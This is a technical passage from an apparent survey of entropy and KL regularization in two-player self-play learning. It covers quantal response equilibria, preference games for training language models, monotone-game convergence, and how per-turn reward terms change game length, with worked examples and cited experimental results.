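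x′Ay + τH(x) − τH(y).

This is called a saddle-point problem. Subtracting the opponent's entropy from each player's payoff would make the two payoffs sum to a constant, but it wouldn't change how either player should play. It also makes no difference here whether the bonus is in the reward or the loss, because no action leads to a later position.

Seat 1's best response has a simple formula. Write [Ay]_a for the expected payoff of action a against y. Setting the derivative of x′Ay + τH(x) to the same value for every action gives [Ay]_a − τ log x(a) = a constant, and therefore

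x(a) ∝ exp([Ay]_a / τ).

Seat 2's best response is y(b) ∝ exp(−[A′x]_b / τ). When both formulas hold, the pair is a logit quantal response equilibrium. Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced it as a statistical model of people who make mistakes and expect others to make them too, and fitted it to experimental data. They showed that as the errors shrink to zero, the logit version approaches a subset of the Nash equilibria.

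The test also explains why the literature can define this equilibrium in two ways. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) first defines it as a pair of policies, each of which maximises its own expected payoff plus its own entropy with the other policy held fixed. The paper then defines it as the solution of a saddle-point problem that contains both entropies. The definitions agree because the opponent's entropy is constant when the opponent's policy is fixed.

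The saddle-point form gives the entropy-regularized game properties that general-sum games often lack. The objective is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so there is only one equilibrium. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Wei and Chi, 2021) gives two algorithms that converge to it, and the bound on the remaining KL divergence shrinks by a constant factor at each step. In both algorithms, each player uses only its own payoffs and entropy term.

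The seats don't need equal weights. If seat 1 has weight τ1 and seat 2 has τ2, the total is τ1H(x) + τ2H(y), which is still separable. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) prove in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* that a continuous-time form of Q-learning converges to a unique quantal response equilibrium in networks of zero-sum games, even when every player has a different exploration rate, as long as all the rates are positive. If some players don't explore, learning can cycle in certain networks.

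The entropy bonus moves the equilibrium away from that of the original game, but by a bounded amount. At the quantal response equilibrium, seat 1 can't raise the sum of its game payoff and its entropy bonus, so any switch that raises its game payoff must lower its entropy bonus by at least as much. With m actions, the bonus is between 0 and τ log m, so seat 1 can gain at most τ log m in game payoff. By the same argument, seat 2 can gain at most τ log n if it has n actions. Exploitability in the original game is therefore at most τ(log m + log n)/2. Cen and colleagues use a bound of this kind to choose τ when they want to approximate an equilibrium of the original game.

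### A two-action example

Let

A = [[2, −1], [−1, 1]],

so seat 1 wins 2 if both seats choose their first action, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 otherwise. If the seats choose their first actions with probabilities p and q, seat 1's expected payoff is

5pq − 2p − 2q + 1.

Without entropy, seat 1 is indifferent between its actions when 5q − 2 = 0, and seat 2 when 5p − 2 = 0. Both therefore play their first action with probability 0.4. With an entropy bonus for each seat, the equilibrium conditions become

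τ log(p/(1 − p)) = 5q − 2

τ log(q/(1 − q)) = 2 − 5p.

Solving these numerically for different weights gives the following results.

| Entropy weight τ | Seat 1's first action | Seat 2's first action | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 |
| Very large | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With τ = 1, seat 1 moves most of the way to uniform play and seat 2 moves slightly away from it, although both have the same bonus. Seat 1 plays its first action more often, which raises seat 2's expected loss from that action, and this affects seat 2's strategy more than its own entropy bonus does.

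At this equilibrium, seat 1's return is about 0.889 and seat 2's is about 0.473, and both could be higher. The table shows what happens if seat 1 raises its probability by 0.01, seat 2 raises its own by 0.002, or both do.

| Change | Seat 1's gain | Seat 2's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seat 1 alone, +0.01 | −0.0002 | +0.0005 |
| Seat 2 alone, +0.002 | +0.0009 | −0.00001 |
| Both | +0.0008 | +0.0003 |

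Each seat loses a little by changing its own policy and gains more when the other changes. Neither has a reason to change alone, and each would change back if the other kept its new policy. If the code subtracted the opponent's entropy, the seats' best responses would be the same, but the joint gain would disappear because one seat's gain would be the other's loss. The seats' total return can therefore change under ordinary competitive play, as long as each seat learns from its own return with the opponent held fixed.

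Code that maximised the seat total would instead make both seats play uniformly, for any table A. The game payoffs cancel, leaving H(x) + H(y), which is largest under uniform play. In the example, the total would rise from 1.362 at the equilibrium to 1.386. Seat 1's return would rise to 0.943, while seat 2's would fall to 0.443. If seat 2 could then respond to seat 1's uniform play, it would lower its probability from 0.5 to about 0.38.

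The worst-case guarantee of a zero-sum game still holds, but for V1, seat 1's return minus seat 2's entropy bonus, rather than for seat 1's return alone. If seat 1 keeps its equilibrium policy, no opponent can push V1 below its equilibrium value of 0.220. For example, if seat 2 switches to always playing its second action, seat 1's return falls from 0.889 to 0.716, but seat 2 loses its entire entropy bonus of 0.669, so V1 rises from 0.220 to 0.716.

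The same reasoning applies to the subtracted KL term that Perolat and colleagues used. In their two-move example, a per-seat KL term with the same weight would move the equilibrium to the same place as the subtracted one.

### Comparing two answers to one prompt

Some methods for training language models set up a one-move game in which each side answers the same prompt and a preference model compares the answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) defines P(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′. The side that answers y receives P(y ≻ y′) and the other receives P(y′ ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ y′), so the game is constant-sum.

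The more common approach is to train a reward model that gives each answer a single score, which can't represent circular preferences. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people judging three answers. Across the population, the second answer beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each with a probability of about 2/3. If the groups are almost equal in size, the equilibrium gives each answer a probability of about 1/3. A reward model scores one answer slightly higher, and a policy trained to maximise that score always gives that answer.

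Preference models are less reliable on answers unlike those they were trained on, so Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty toward a reference policy μ. Their regularized preference is

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τKL(π‖μ) + τKL(π′‖μ).

Each side pays for its own divergence from μ and receives credit for the other side's. The game remains constant-sum, and they prove that it has a unique equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a quantal response equilibrium. The best response to an opponent π′ is

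π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π′)/τ),

so the reference policy takes the place of uniform play. For example, with τ = 0.1, an answer that beats the opponent 60% of the time has its reference probability multiplied by e, or about 2.7, relative to an answer that beats it 50% of the time.

Suppose the code leaves out the credit and each side pays only its own penalty. The two returns then add up to

1 − τKL(π‖μ) − τKL(π′‖μ).

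Neither side chooses the prompt, and neither side's answer affects the text the other starts from, so each KL term depends on only one policy. The sum of the two terms varies during training but is separable, so every best response stays the same.

The training algorithm that Munos and colleagues use leaves out the credit. For an answer y to prompt x, their policy gradient is

∇log π(y|x) · (P(y ≻ y′|x) − ½ − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x))).

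The score does not include the opponent's KL term. Including it would add the same expected amount to the score of every answer y, so it would act as a baseline and not change the expected update. This holds only if the code keeps the opponent fixed. Otherwise, the two KL terms could cancel.

Leaving out the credit doesn't affect the usual measure of distance from equilibrium either. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures how much an opponent could gain by switching from a copy of the policy to a best response, with KL penalties included. The credit the opponent receives for the policy's divergence is the same before and after the switch, so it cancels. An auditor can therefore add up each seat's possible gain from switching, using the per-seat returns that the code already records. This sum measures distance from equilibrium in the regularized game, and as the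 two-action example shows, it can be 0 while exploitability in the original game is positive.

Munos and colleagues tested several choices of opponent on a text summarization task, with a large language model as the judge. Their main method, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent, rather than the current policy alone, with probabilities proportional to π^(1−β) μ^β. The version with β = 0.125 was preferred to all 13 other models tested. It won 59% of the time against plain self-play and 84% against a model trained only against the reference policy. They didn't tune each method separately, and they present the results as an illustration rather than proof that one method is better.

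### Other penalties and their results

The argument doesn't depend on the form of the KL divergence. Any penalty that depends only on a side's own policy is separable. Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, use this freedom to study the game

P(π ≻ π′) − τR(π, μ) + τR(π′, μ),

where R is any convex measure of distance from the reference policy. Their loss adds only the learner's own penalty to an existing self-play method called SPPO, which has no penalty toward the reference. Their convergence proof shows why this is enough. They start from the condition that the learner can't improve its own regularized payoff against the equilibrium policy, then insert the opponent's penalty, which is a constant and leaves the condition unchanged.

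They trained three language models using a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters and measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that corrects for judges' bias towards long answers.

| Base model | SPPO, no penalty | With a tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% |

More training didn't close the gap. SPPO's best result in nine iterations on Mistral-7B was 29.2%, while the regularized version reached 35.4% in three. Tang and colleagues think the penalty helps because it keeps the policy close to answers that the preference model can judge accurately. The experiments compare a penalty with no penalty, so they don't test whether subtracting the opponent's penalty matters, and the only evidence on that point is the proof.

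The choice of penalty made a large difference. On Mistral-7B, the usual KL(π‖μ) alone gave a win rate of 34.2%, and a chi-squared penalty gave 30.0%. Combining KL(π‖μ) with the reverse direction, KL(μ‖π), gave the best result. Strengthening the KL(μ‖π) penalty shortened answers but, when it was used alone, also lowered the win rate. KL(μ‖π) alone also doesn't meet the convexity condition in the convergence proof, although the combination does. All of these penalties pass the separability test, but passing it doesn't determine how well an algorithm will converge or whether the resulting equilibrium is good.

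The penalties also made answers more varied. Tang and colleagues measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlapped, so a lower score means more variety. The score was 0.758 for SPPO after three iterations and 0.691 with KL(π‖μ). The reference model had many good answers to each prompt, and the penalty preserved them by keeping the trained model close to it, although KL penalties are often expected to reduce variety.

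Length and format terms pass the test in these games if they depend only on a side's own answer. A bonus that pays both sides when their answers differ would fail, because the chance of two answers matching depends on both policies. Even a plain KL penalty can fail in a game with more than one move, because each side's text then affects the situations in which the other writes.

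## Entropy and KL terms in games with many moves

In a game with several moves, each seat influences which positions the other has to play. Seat 1's expected entropy bonus over an episode is

τ Σ_h m(h) · o(h) · H(π1 at h),

where the sum runs over every point h at which seat 1 might have to move. The factor m(h) is the product of the probabilities of seat 1's own earlier moves on the way to h, and o(h) is the same product for seat 2's moves and for chance events such as dealt cards. In a one-move game both factors are 1, so the bonus depends only on seat 1's policy. In a longer game o(h) depends on seat 2's policy, so a bonus in the return usually fails the separability test.

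### A game with two branches

Suppose seat 2 moves first. If it goes left, seat 1 has one legal move and the game is a draw. If it goes right, seat 1 has eight legal moves, all of which lose 0.1 to seat 2. The code adds an entropy bonus with weight τ = 0.1 to the return.

If seat 2 goes right with probability q and seat 1 then plays policy x, seat 1's expected bonus is 0.1 · q · H(x). This product can't be written as a sum of two terms that each depend on only one seat's policy. Such a sum would give 0 in the four-policy check from the previous section, but comparing "right" with "left" for seat 2, and uniform play with "always the same move" for seat 1, gives 0.1 · log 8, or about 0.21.

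With a per-seat bonus, right is worth 0.1 to seat 2 and left is worth 0. Seat 2 correctly prefers right, and its own entropy bonus makes it go right about 73% of the time. With a subtracted bonus, seat 2 also loses the amount of seat 1's entropy bonus, so right is worth 0.1 − 0.21 = −0.11. Seat 2 now goes right only 25% of the time, giving up game payoff to leave seat 1 without a choice.

The per-seat bonus distorts other games by giving the seats a reason to cooperate. Take the attack-or-wait game again, but let a player who attacks while the other waits win 0.3. If both wait, each then picks one of 1,000 equally good moves and the game is a draw. With τ = 0.1, that last choice earns each seat a bonus of 0.1 · log 1000, or about 0.69. If the other seat waits with probability q, waiting is worth 0.69q − 0.3 more than attacking, so a seat's own probability p of waiting satisfies

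log(p/(1 − p)) = 6.9q − 3.

This has three solutions, in which each seat waits with probability 0.08, 0.34 or 0.98. At 0.98, the seats almost always pass up the attack so that both can collect the later bonus. With a subtracted bonus, the two later bonuses cancel, and in the only equilibrium each seat waits with probability about 0.05.

A KL penalty toward uniform play is equivalent to an entropy bonus at a single decision, but not across a whole game. The two terms differ by a multiple of log n, where n is the number of legal moves, and n changes from position to position. The table shows what seat 1 receives at three kinds of position when either term has a weight of 0.1.

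| Seat 1's position | Entropy bonus | KL penalty toward uniform play |
|---|---|---|
| One legal move | 0 | 0 |
| Eight equally good moves | 0.21 | 0 |
| Eight moves, one of them better by 1 | about 0 | −0.21 |

If the code subtracts the KL penalty, seat 2 receives these amounts with the opposite sign, so it has a reason to look for positions where only one of seat 1's moves is good. In the two-branch game, the KL penalty is 0 on both sides, so seat 2 goes right 73% of the time with or without subtraction. In a language-model game where the return includes a subtracted KL penalty, seat 2 would gain by drawing seat 1 into text that has low probability under the reference policy.

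### Regularized games in theory and in code

Theoretical work often studies Markov games, which move from state to state depending on both seats' actions and on chance. Cen and colleagues define the entropy-regularized version by a single value,

V = E[Σ_t γ^t (r_t − τ log π1(a_t) + τ log π2(b_t))],

where r_t is the game payoff to seat 1 at step t, and a_t and b_t are the two seats' actions. Seat 1 maximises V and seat 2 minimises it. The average of −log π1(a_t) is seat 1's entropy, so the two entropies enter with opposite signs. This is the subtracted version, and the game stays zero-sum.

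Self-play code usually gives both seats' entropies the same sign, and often puts them in the loss instead of the return. In a one-move game all these versions have the same solution. In a longer game, each of them still leads to a policy of the form

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ)

at every position, but Q(a), the value of playing a, includes different things.

| Where the entropy goes | What Q counts after the move | Chance that seat 2 goes right |
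|---|---|---|
| Return, per seat | Game payoff and the seat's own later entropy | 73% |
| Return, subtracted | Game payoff and own later entropy, minus the opponent's | 25% |
| Loss only | Game payoff | 73% |

In the attack-or-wait game with 1,000 later moves, both seats wait about 5% of the time when entropy is only in the loss, as they do with subtraction. The loss term still affects how a seat values a position, because Q is based on both seats continuing to play somewhat randomly.

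The bound on exploitability from one-move games carries over, but it becomes weaker. If seat 1 makes at most T1 decisions with m moves each, and seat 2 at most T2 decisions with n moves each, then the exploitability of the solution in the original game is at most

τ(T1 log m + T2 log n)/2

for all three versions. With τ = 0.1 and 20 decisions of eight moves for each seat, this comes to about 4.2. Exploitability can't exceed 1 in a game that pays +1 or −1, so the bound guarantees nothing there. The actual error may be much smaller.

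### Dividing by the opponent's probability

Perolat and colleagues compare their subtracted KL penalty with a per-seat one that divides the log-ratio by o(h). With the per-seat penalty, a player who takes action a loses

(η/o(h)) · log(π(a)/ρ(a))

and the opponent's reward doesn't change. The division by o(h) makes the per-seat term separable. Play reaches h with probability m(h) · o(h), so seat 1's expected penalty is

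η Σ_h m(h) · o(h) · (1/o(h)) · KL(π1‖ρ at h) = η Σ_h m(h) · KL(π1‖ρ at h).

The factor o(h) cancels, leaving an expression that depends only on seat 1's policy. Each seat has the same best responses as in a zero-sum game, even though the two returns don't sum to a constant.

The same division fixes the entropy bonus in the two-branch game. If seat 2 goes right 25% of the time, seat 1's bonus on each visit is four times as large (0.83 instead of 0.21), and its average over all episodes is 0.21. If seat 2 goes right 1% of the time, the bonus on each visit is about 21, and the average is still 0.21.

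A bonus of 21 on one episode in a hundred makes the estimated returns very noisy. Perolat and colleagues consider the subtracted version better suited to learning from sampled games because it avoids the division. The division also pushes play toward uniform in positions that the opponent rarely enters. At a position with o(h) = 0.01, a weight of 0.1 acts like a weight of 10. A move worth 1 more than another is then only e^0.1, or about 1.1, times as likely to be played, compared with about 22,000 times without the division. Play there stays close to uniform until the opponent enters the position more often, which lowers the effective weight.

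### Monotone games and convergence

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence for a class of games that they call monotone. Let V1 and V2 be the two seats' expected returns, added terms included. For two pairs of policies, (π1, π2) and (μ1, μ2), define for each seat i

Ω_i = V_i(π1, π2) − V_i(μ1, π2) − V_i(π1, μ2) + V_i(μ1, μ2).

A two-player game is monotone if Ω1 + Ω2 ≤ 0 for every choice of the two pairs.

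Since the game payoffs cancel in V1 + V2, the sum Ω1 + Ω2 is the same four-term difference that the separability check computes. Swapping π1 and μ1 reverses its sign, so if it is never positive, it is also never negative and must always be 0. For two seats, a game is therefore monotone exactly when its added terms pass the separability test. Zero-sum games and games with the divided per-seat penalty are both monotone.

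The proof measures the distance D between the current policies and the equilibrium. D adds up KL(π*‖π) over every point where a seat moves, where π* is the equilibrium policy and π the current one, and weights each point by the probability of that seat's own equilibrium moves leading there. The learning rule is an idealised one, called Follow the Regularized Leader. Each player keeps a running total of how much each action has been worth and, with entropy as the regularizer, plays actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their totals. With the divided penalty, D changes at the rate

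dD/dt = G + Ω − ηD.

Here G is the seats' total gain if each played its current policy against the other's equilibrium policy. G can't be positive, because no policy does better than the equilibrium policy against an equilibrium opponent. Ω, the sum Ω1 + Ω2 for the current and equilibrium policies, is 0 in a monotone game. D therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt).

The sum of the two returns enters this equation only through Ω. As long as the sum is separable, it can rise and fall during training without affecting convergence. A plain per-seat penalty lacks the division, so Ω can be positive and the proof no longer works. The attack-or-wait game shows that this can be a real problem, since it has three equilibria and a learner's starting point may determine where it ends up.

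Without an added term, −ηD disappears. If the equilibrium gives every action positive probability, G is also 0, so D never shrinks and the policies cycle. With the subtracted term, D shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ζηt). Here ζ is the smallest probability with which the opponent and chance allow a player to reach any of its decision points, under any policies that training can pass through. If ζ is 0.01, the guaranteed rate is a hundred times slower than with the division.

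These results assume exact values and continuous updates. A training run has neither, but the equation still shows which property of the added terms matters.

### Moving the reference policy

Both versions converge to the equilibrium of the regularized game, not of the original one. Perolat and colleagues remove this bias by solving a series of regularized games. The reference policy is uniform play in the first game and the previous game's solution in each later one.

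If the solution stops changing, it equals its own reference policy. The KL penalty is then at its minimum of 0, so a small change of policy has no first-order effect on the penalty. If a small change gave either player a first-order gain in game payoff, the solution would have moved. The game payoff changes in proportion to how much of another policy a player mixes in, so switching to that policy entirely can't help, and the policies are an equilibrium of the original game.

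The two-action example from the previous section shows the effect. In its original equilibrium, both players choose their first action with probability 0.4. With the weight still at 1, solving each game numerically gives these results.

| Game in the series | Seat 1's first action | Seat 2's first action | Exploitability in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.078 |
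| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.041 |
| 7 | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.011 |

Exploitability falls even though the penalty's weight never decreases. Perolat and colleagues prove that the series converges to an equilibrium in monotone games when every equilibrium of the original game gives every action positive probability. They conjecture that the positive-probability condition is unnecessary.

DeepNash, the Stratego agent, uses this method with the subtracted penalty, but it never solves each game exactly. According to *EMAgnet*, it approximates each solution with a moving average of the network's parameters and blends gradually from one reference policy to the next. Holeček and Lisý contrast this method with Sokota and colleagues' magnetic mirror descent, which includes a KL term toward a fixed reference in the policy update. With a fixed reference, the algorithm is guaranteed to converge only to a quantal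 response equilibrium, so some exploitability remains however long training lasts.

Perolat and colleagues tested their approach with neural networks on Leduc poker, a small game with 936 situations in which a player may have to act. They measured NashConv (twice the exploitability), which is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Their best NashConv was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play, and no better than 0.2 for the algorithms in a standard software library.

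The 0.10 came from gradually lowering η from 1 to 0.05, not from moving the reference policy. Training sometimes diverged when the final value was smaller. In a separate experiment, η stayed fixed and the reference policy changed every 75,000 steps, blending from the old to the new one over the first half of each period. Training then converged even when η was very large, so this weight needed less careful tuning.

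### Results from larger games

Several 2026 papers compare regularized methods on larger games. They differ in whether the added term enters the value target, the return that the code trains its value estimates to predict.

| Method | Added term in the value target | Added term in the policy update only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepNash's method | Subtracted KL, moving reference | None |
| PPO, as Rudolph and colleagues run it | None | Entropy |
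| Magnetic mirror descent, as Rudolph and colleagues run it | None | Entropy and KL |
| KLENT | None | Entropy, and KL to the current policy |
| *EMAgnet* | None | KL to a moving average, and a small entropy term |

In every method except DeepNash's, the players' returns contain only the game payoff and sum to zero. Logged returns would therefore show no trace of the regularization, even though it changes the policy.

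Rudolph and colleagues argue that Leduc poker is a poor guide to larger games, because doing well in it means learning precise probabilities for a few situations that recur often. They implemented exact exploitability calculations for five games with between 6 million and 27 million situations each. One is a version of liar's dice, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. On each game, they tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms with three random seeds, then ran the best five with ten new seeds. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

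The generic policy-gradient methods PPO, PPG (a PPO variant) and magnetic mirror descent did best, and performed about equally. DeepNash's method matched them in a few cases but usually had higher exploitability. In all five games, the weight on its reward penalty was one of its two most influential settings. DeepNash's method also differs from PPO in other ways, so these results don't show that a term in the loss is better than a term in the return. Rudolph and colleagues add that four of their games are fairly similar, and that a wider search or longer training might have helped the weaker methods.

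The amount of entropy mattered more than which generic method was used. Entropy weights between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability, while the defaults in seven common libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Rudolph and colleagues think earlier studies may have underrated PPO because they used too little entropy.

For one-move games, Ota and colleagues prove that two players using KLENT converge from any nearby starting point if

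α(α + 2β) > ‖R‖²/4,

where α is the entropy weight and β the KL weight. R is the payoff table, and ‖R‖ is the most by which R can lengthen a vector of length 1. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 if two coins match and the other wins 1 if they don't, ‖R‖ = 2, so the left side has to exceed 1. With α = 0.5 and β = 1 it is 1.25, and the policies converge. With α = 0.3 it is 0.69, and they oscillate. An earlier condition from Sokota and colleagues, αβ > ‖R‖², guarantees convergence in this game only when αβ exceeds 4.

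The board-game experiments use α = 0.03 and β = 0.1, which make the left side only 0.0069. The theorem mentioned earlier for games of bounded length covers turn-based board games like these, and its proof works backwards from the end of the game. Once the values of the final positions settle, the values used to update the policy one move earlier are fixed, and each update multiplies that policy's remaining error in log-probability ratios by β/(α + β), or about 0.77. Earlier positions then settle in turn, back to the start. In matching pennies both players choose at once, so neither faces fixed values and the argument doesn't apply. The proof makes little use of the payoffs summing to zero, and Ota and colleagues suggest it may extend to general-sum games.

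They also ran a version with entropy in the return. After 800 million simulator evaluations on a 9×9 Go board, it won 14% of games against a fixed opponent, while KLENT won 89%. The placement of the entropy may not explain the whole difference, because that version also had no KL term, and removing the KL term had weakened KLENT too. A cleaner test would keep both terms and change only where the entropy is added.

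Another drawback of the ordinary entropy bonus is that it pushes probability toward all moves equally, even though most moves in large games are bad. *EMAgnet* replaces uniform play as the target with a moving average of the policy's parameters, so the pull toward a bad move fades as the policy plays it less. The penalty vanishes when the policy stops changing, so, as with the series of regularized games, its weight doesn't have to be reduced.

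To test this, the *EMAgnet* experiments add bad moves to small games. In the "forfeit" versions, a player can always give up, for a payoff 1 lower than the worst ordinary loss. In the "control" versions, a player chooses a move by walking to a square on a grid, and forfeits if it doesn't arrive within a few steps. The table gives exploitability in some of these games. The baseline is PPO with an entropy bonus, using whichever of two schedules for reducing the bonus did better.

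| Game | PPO with entropy bonus | *EMAgnet*, current policy | *EMAgnet*, averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| The same, with forfeits | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Goofspiel (a bidding card game), control version | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

In plain rock-paper-scissors, the methods showed no statistically significant difference. In the other eight games tested, at least one of the two *EMAgnet* policies had significantly lower exploitability than both baselines. In the control version of rock-paper-scissors, the policy trained with the entropy bonus kept forfeiting while the bonus was large. By the time the bonus was small enough for the policy to stop forfeiting, it was too small to keep the policy mixing its moves, and play settled close to a single move.

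## Terms paid every turn and the length of the game

The entropy and KL terms in the previous section varied with the position. Other terms, such as a reward of 0.05 for each correctly formatted move, are about the same on every turn, so their total depends mainly on how long the game lasts. A positive term gives both players a reason to prolong the game, as the 0.1 bonus per turn did in the first section, and a negative term gives both a reason to shorten it.

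### Which terms favour long games

The sign of a per-turn term matters because the term stops when the game ends, so a seat compares what it would earn on later turns with 0. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes this effect in imitation learning, where a single agent is rewarded for resembling an expert. A reward that is always positive acts as a survival bonus even when the agent imitates the expert badly, while a penalty on every step pushes the agent to end the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias.

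The table sorts the usual terms by sign, assuming the code adds them to the return. A term that appears only in the loss has no such effect.

| Term | Amount per turn | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, discrete actions | Zero or positive | Longer games |
| Entropy bonus, continuous actions | Either sign | Depends on the policy |
| Reward for a valid move | Positive | Longer games |
| Bonus for a short response | Zero or positive | Longer games |
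| KL penalty | Zero or negative on average | Shorter games |
| Time penalty | Negative | Shorter games |
| Penalty for a long response | Zero or negative | Shorter games |

Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous, such as the force a robot applies at a joint. A uniform distribution has an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69, over the interval from −1 to 1, but about −1.61 over an interval of width 0.2. The same bonus can therefore favour long episodes early in training and short ones later, when the policy has narrowed.

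*Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) demonstrates the effect with a single agent that walks along a chain of five positions and loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the far end. At first its entropy bonus was about 0.14 per step, so it gained about 0.09 per step by not finishing. With a fixed entropy weight, it made almost no progress. It learned to finish when Yu and colleagues used entropy only in the policy update, or when they subtracted a running average from the bonus so that it averaged zero. In another test, a two-legged robot did the splits and stayed there until the time limit, collecting entropy rewards instead of walking.

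A designer can make a length term positive or negative. Subtracting 0.5 from the brevity bonus that Yuan and colleagues use would turn it into a penalty with the same incentive to shorten a response. At 500 tokens, the bonus adds 0.38 to a seat's reward each turn, while the penalty would subtract 0.12. Over ten extra turns of that length, the seat would gain 3.8 with the bonus and lose 1.2 with the penalty.

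### An end-or-continue game

Suppose two players take turns. On each turn, the mover can either end the game and win 0.4 from the other player, or pass. The mover also gets 0.05 either way, and the discount factor is 0.99 per turn.

If both seats always pass, the mover's future bonuses are worth

0.05 · (0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.05 · 0.9801/0.0199 ≈ 2.46.

This is more than the 0.4 for ending, so always passing is an equilibrium. Ending at once is also an equilibrium, because if the other seat will end the game on its next turn, passing gives the mover about −0.40 and ending gives it 0.4.

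Without the bonus, ending the game immediately is the only equilibrium. The bonus fails the separability test because the length of the game depends on both policies. The four-policy check gives about 4.90 instead of 0 when the two policies for each seat are "always pass" and "always end".

Now suppose the code charges each bonus to the opponent. If both always pass, the mover pays for the opponent's next bonus, then receives its own, and so on. Its future is worth

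−0.05 · 0.99 + 0.05 · 0.99² − … = −0.05 · 0.99/1.99 ≈ −0.025,

so it ends the game and takes the 0.4.

A penalty of 0.05 per turn gives the players a shared reason to end the game. This does no harm when ending it is already the right move, but it can also make a player resign. Suppose the player who ends the game loses 0.4 and the other gains 0.4, as if the first had resigned from an even position. Without the penalty, neither player would resign. With it, a player whose opponent never resigns faces future penalties of 2.46, so it does better to resign and lose 0.4. In one equilibrium, player 1 always resigns and player 2 never does, and in another the roles are reversed. In a third, each player resigns with a probability of about 5% on each of its turns.

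### What limits the incentive to prolong a game

In the version with a positive bonus, a player that passes gives its opponent the chance to win the 0.4. Passing is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent passes at least 95% of the time. Learners that start by choosing at random pass half the time, so they would learn to end the game. For passing to be worthwhile against an opponent that passes half the time, the bonus would have to exceed 0.82 per turn.

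Learners that don't yet know how to win may start much closer to the long-game equilibrium. For example, if Straka and colleagues had started training on full-size maps and given a bonus every turn, both players would have received it for many episodes before either learned to find the enemy base and end the game.

A known last turn removes the passing equilibrium. Suppose the game is a draw after turn 50 and both players can see the turn number. The mover on turn 50 has no later bonuses to wait for, so it ends the game for 0.4. The mover on turn 49 expects this and ends the game first. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier turn. The standard example is the centipede game, in which a player who passes loses out if the other then stops, but gains if the other passes too. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026)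 notes that backward induction ends that game at the first decision. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) calls backward induction a poor predictor of what people do in experiments.

Reinforcement learners don't always follow it either. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested pairs of learners on a 50-step centipede game. Some pairs trained with PPO learned to continue to the end within 500 episodes. Pairs of Q-learners that began with random moves stopped early, because two random players reach the second stage only 25% of the time. With another exploration rule, most pairs stopped early but a few kept going.

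Learners can also cooperate when cooperation isn't an equilibrium. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), simple Q-learners often cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when the reward for joint cooperation was high. They had no memory of earlier moves, so neither could punish the other for defecting. When both defected, their estimates of the value of defecting fell quickly, and they went back to cooperating. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes how cooperation varies with the learning rate and the discount factor. Self-play learners might therefore prolong a game even if it has a known last turn, although none of these experiments added a per-turn bonus to a zero-sum game.

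The size of the bonus matters too. In tic-tac-toe, seat 1 has at most five turns, so a bonus of 0.05 per move adds at most 0.25. If a win pays 1 and a draw pays 0, no seat gains by giving up a win for a longer draw, though a seat sure of winning can still gain by delaying the win. Games without a fixed end limit the total bonus much less. In the end-or-continue game, any bonus above about 0.008 per turn makes always passing an equilibrium.

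### Game length in two-player experiments

The clearest measurements come from Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) always gave the player who missed the ball a reward of −1, and varied the scorer's reward from 1 down to −1. Lowering the scorer's reward penalizes ending a rally instead of rewarding each hit, but it also gives both players a reason to keep the ball in play. The table gives averages over ten test games.

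| Scorer's reward | Seat total per point | Paddle hits per point | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | −1 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | −1.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | −2 | 655 | 393 |

Rallies didn't become longer until the scorer lost almost as much as the player who missed. The two longest averages had standard deviations of more than 500 hits, because the players only sometimes found a way to keep the ball going almost forever.

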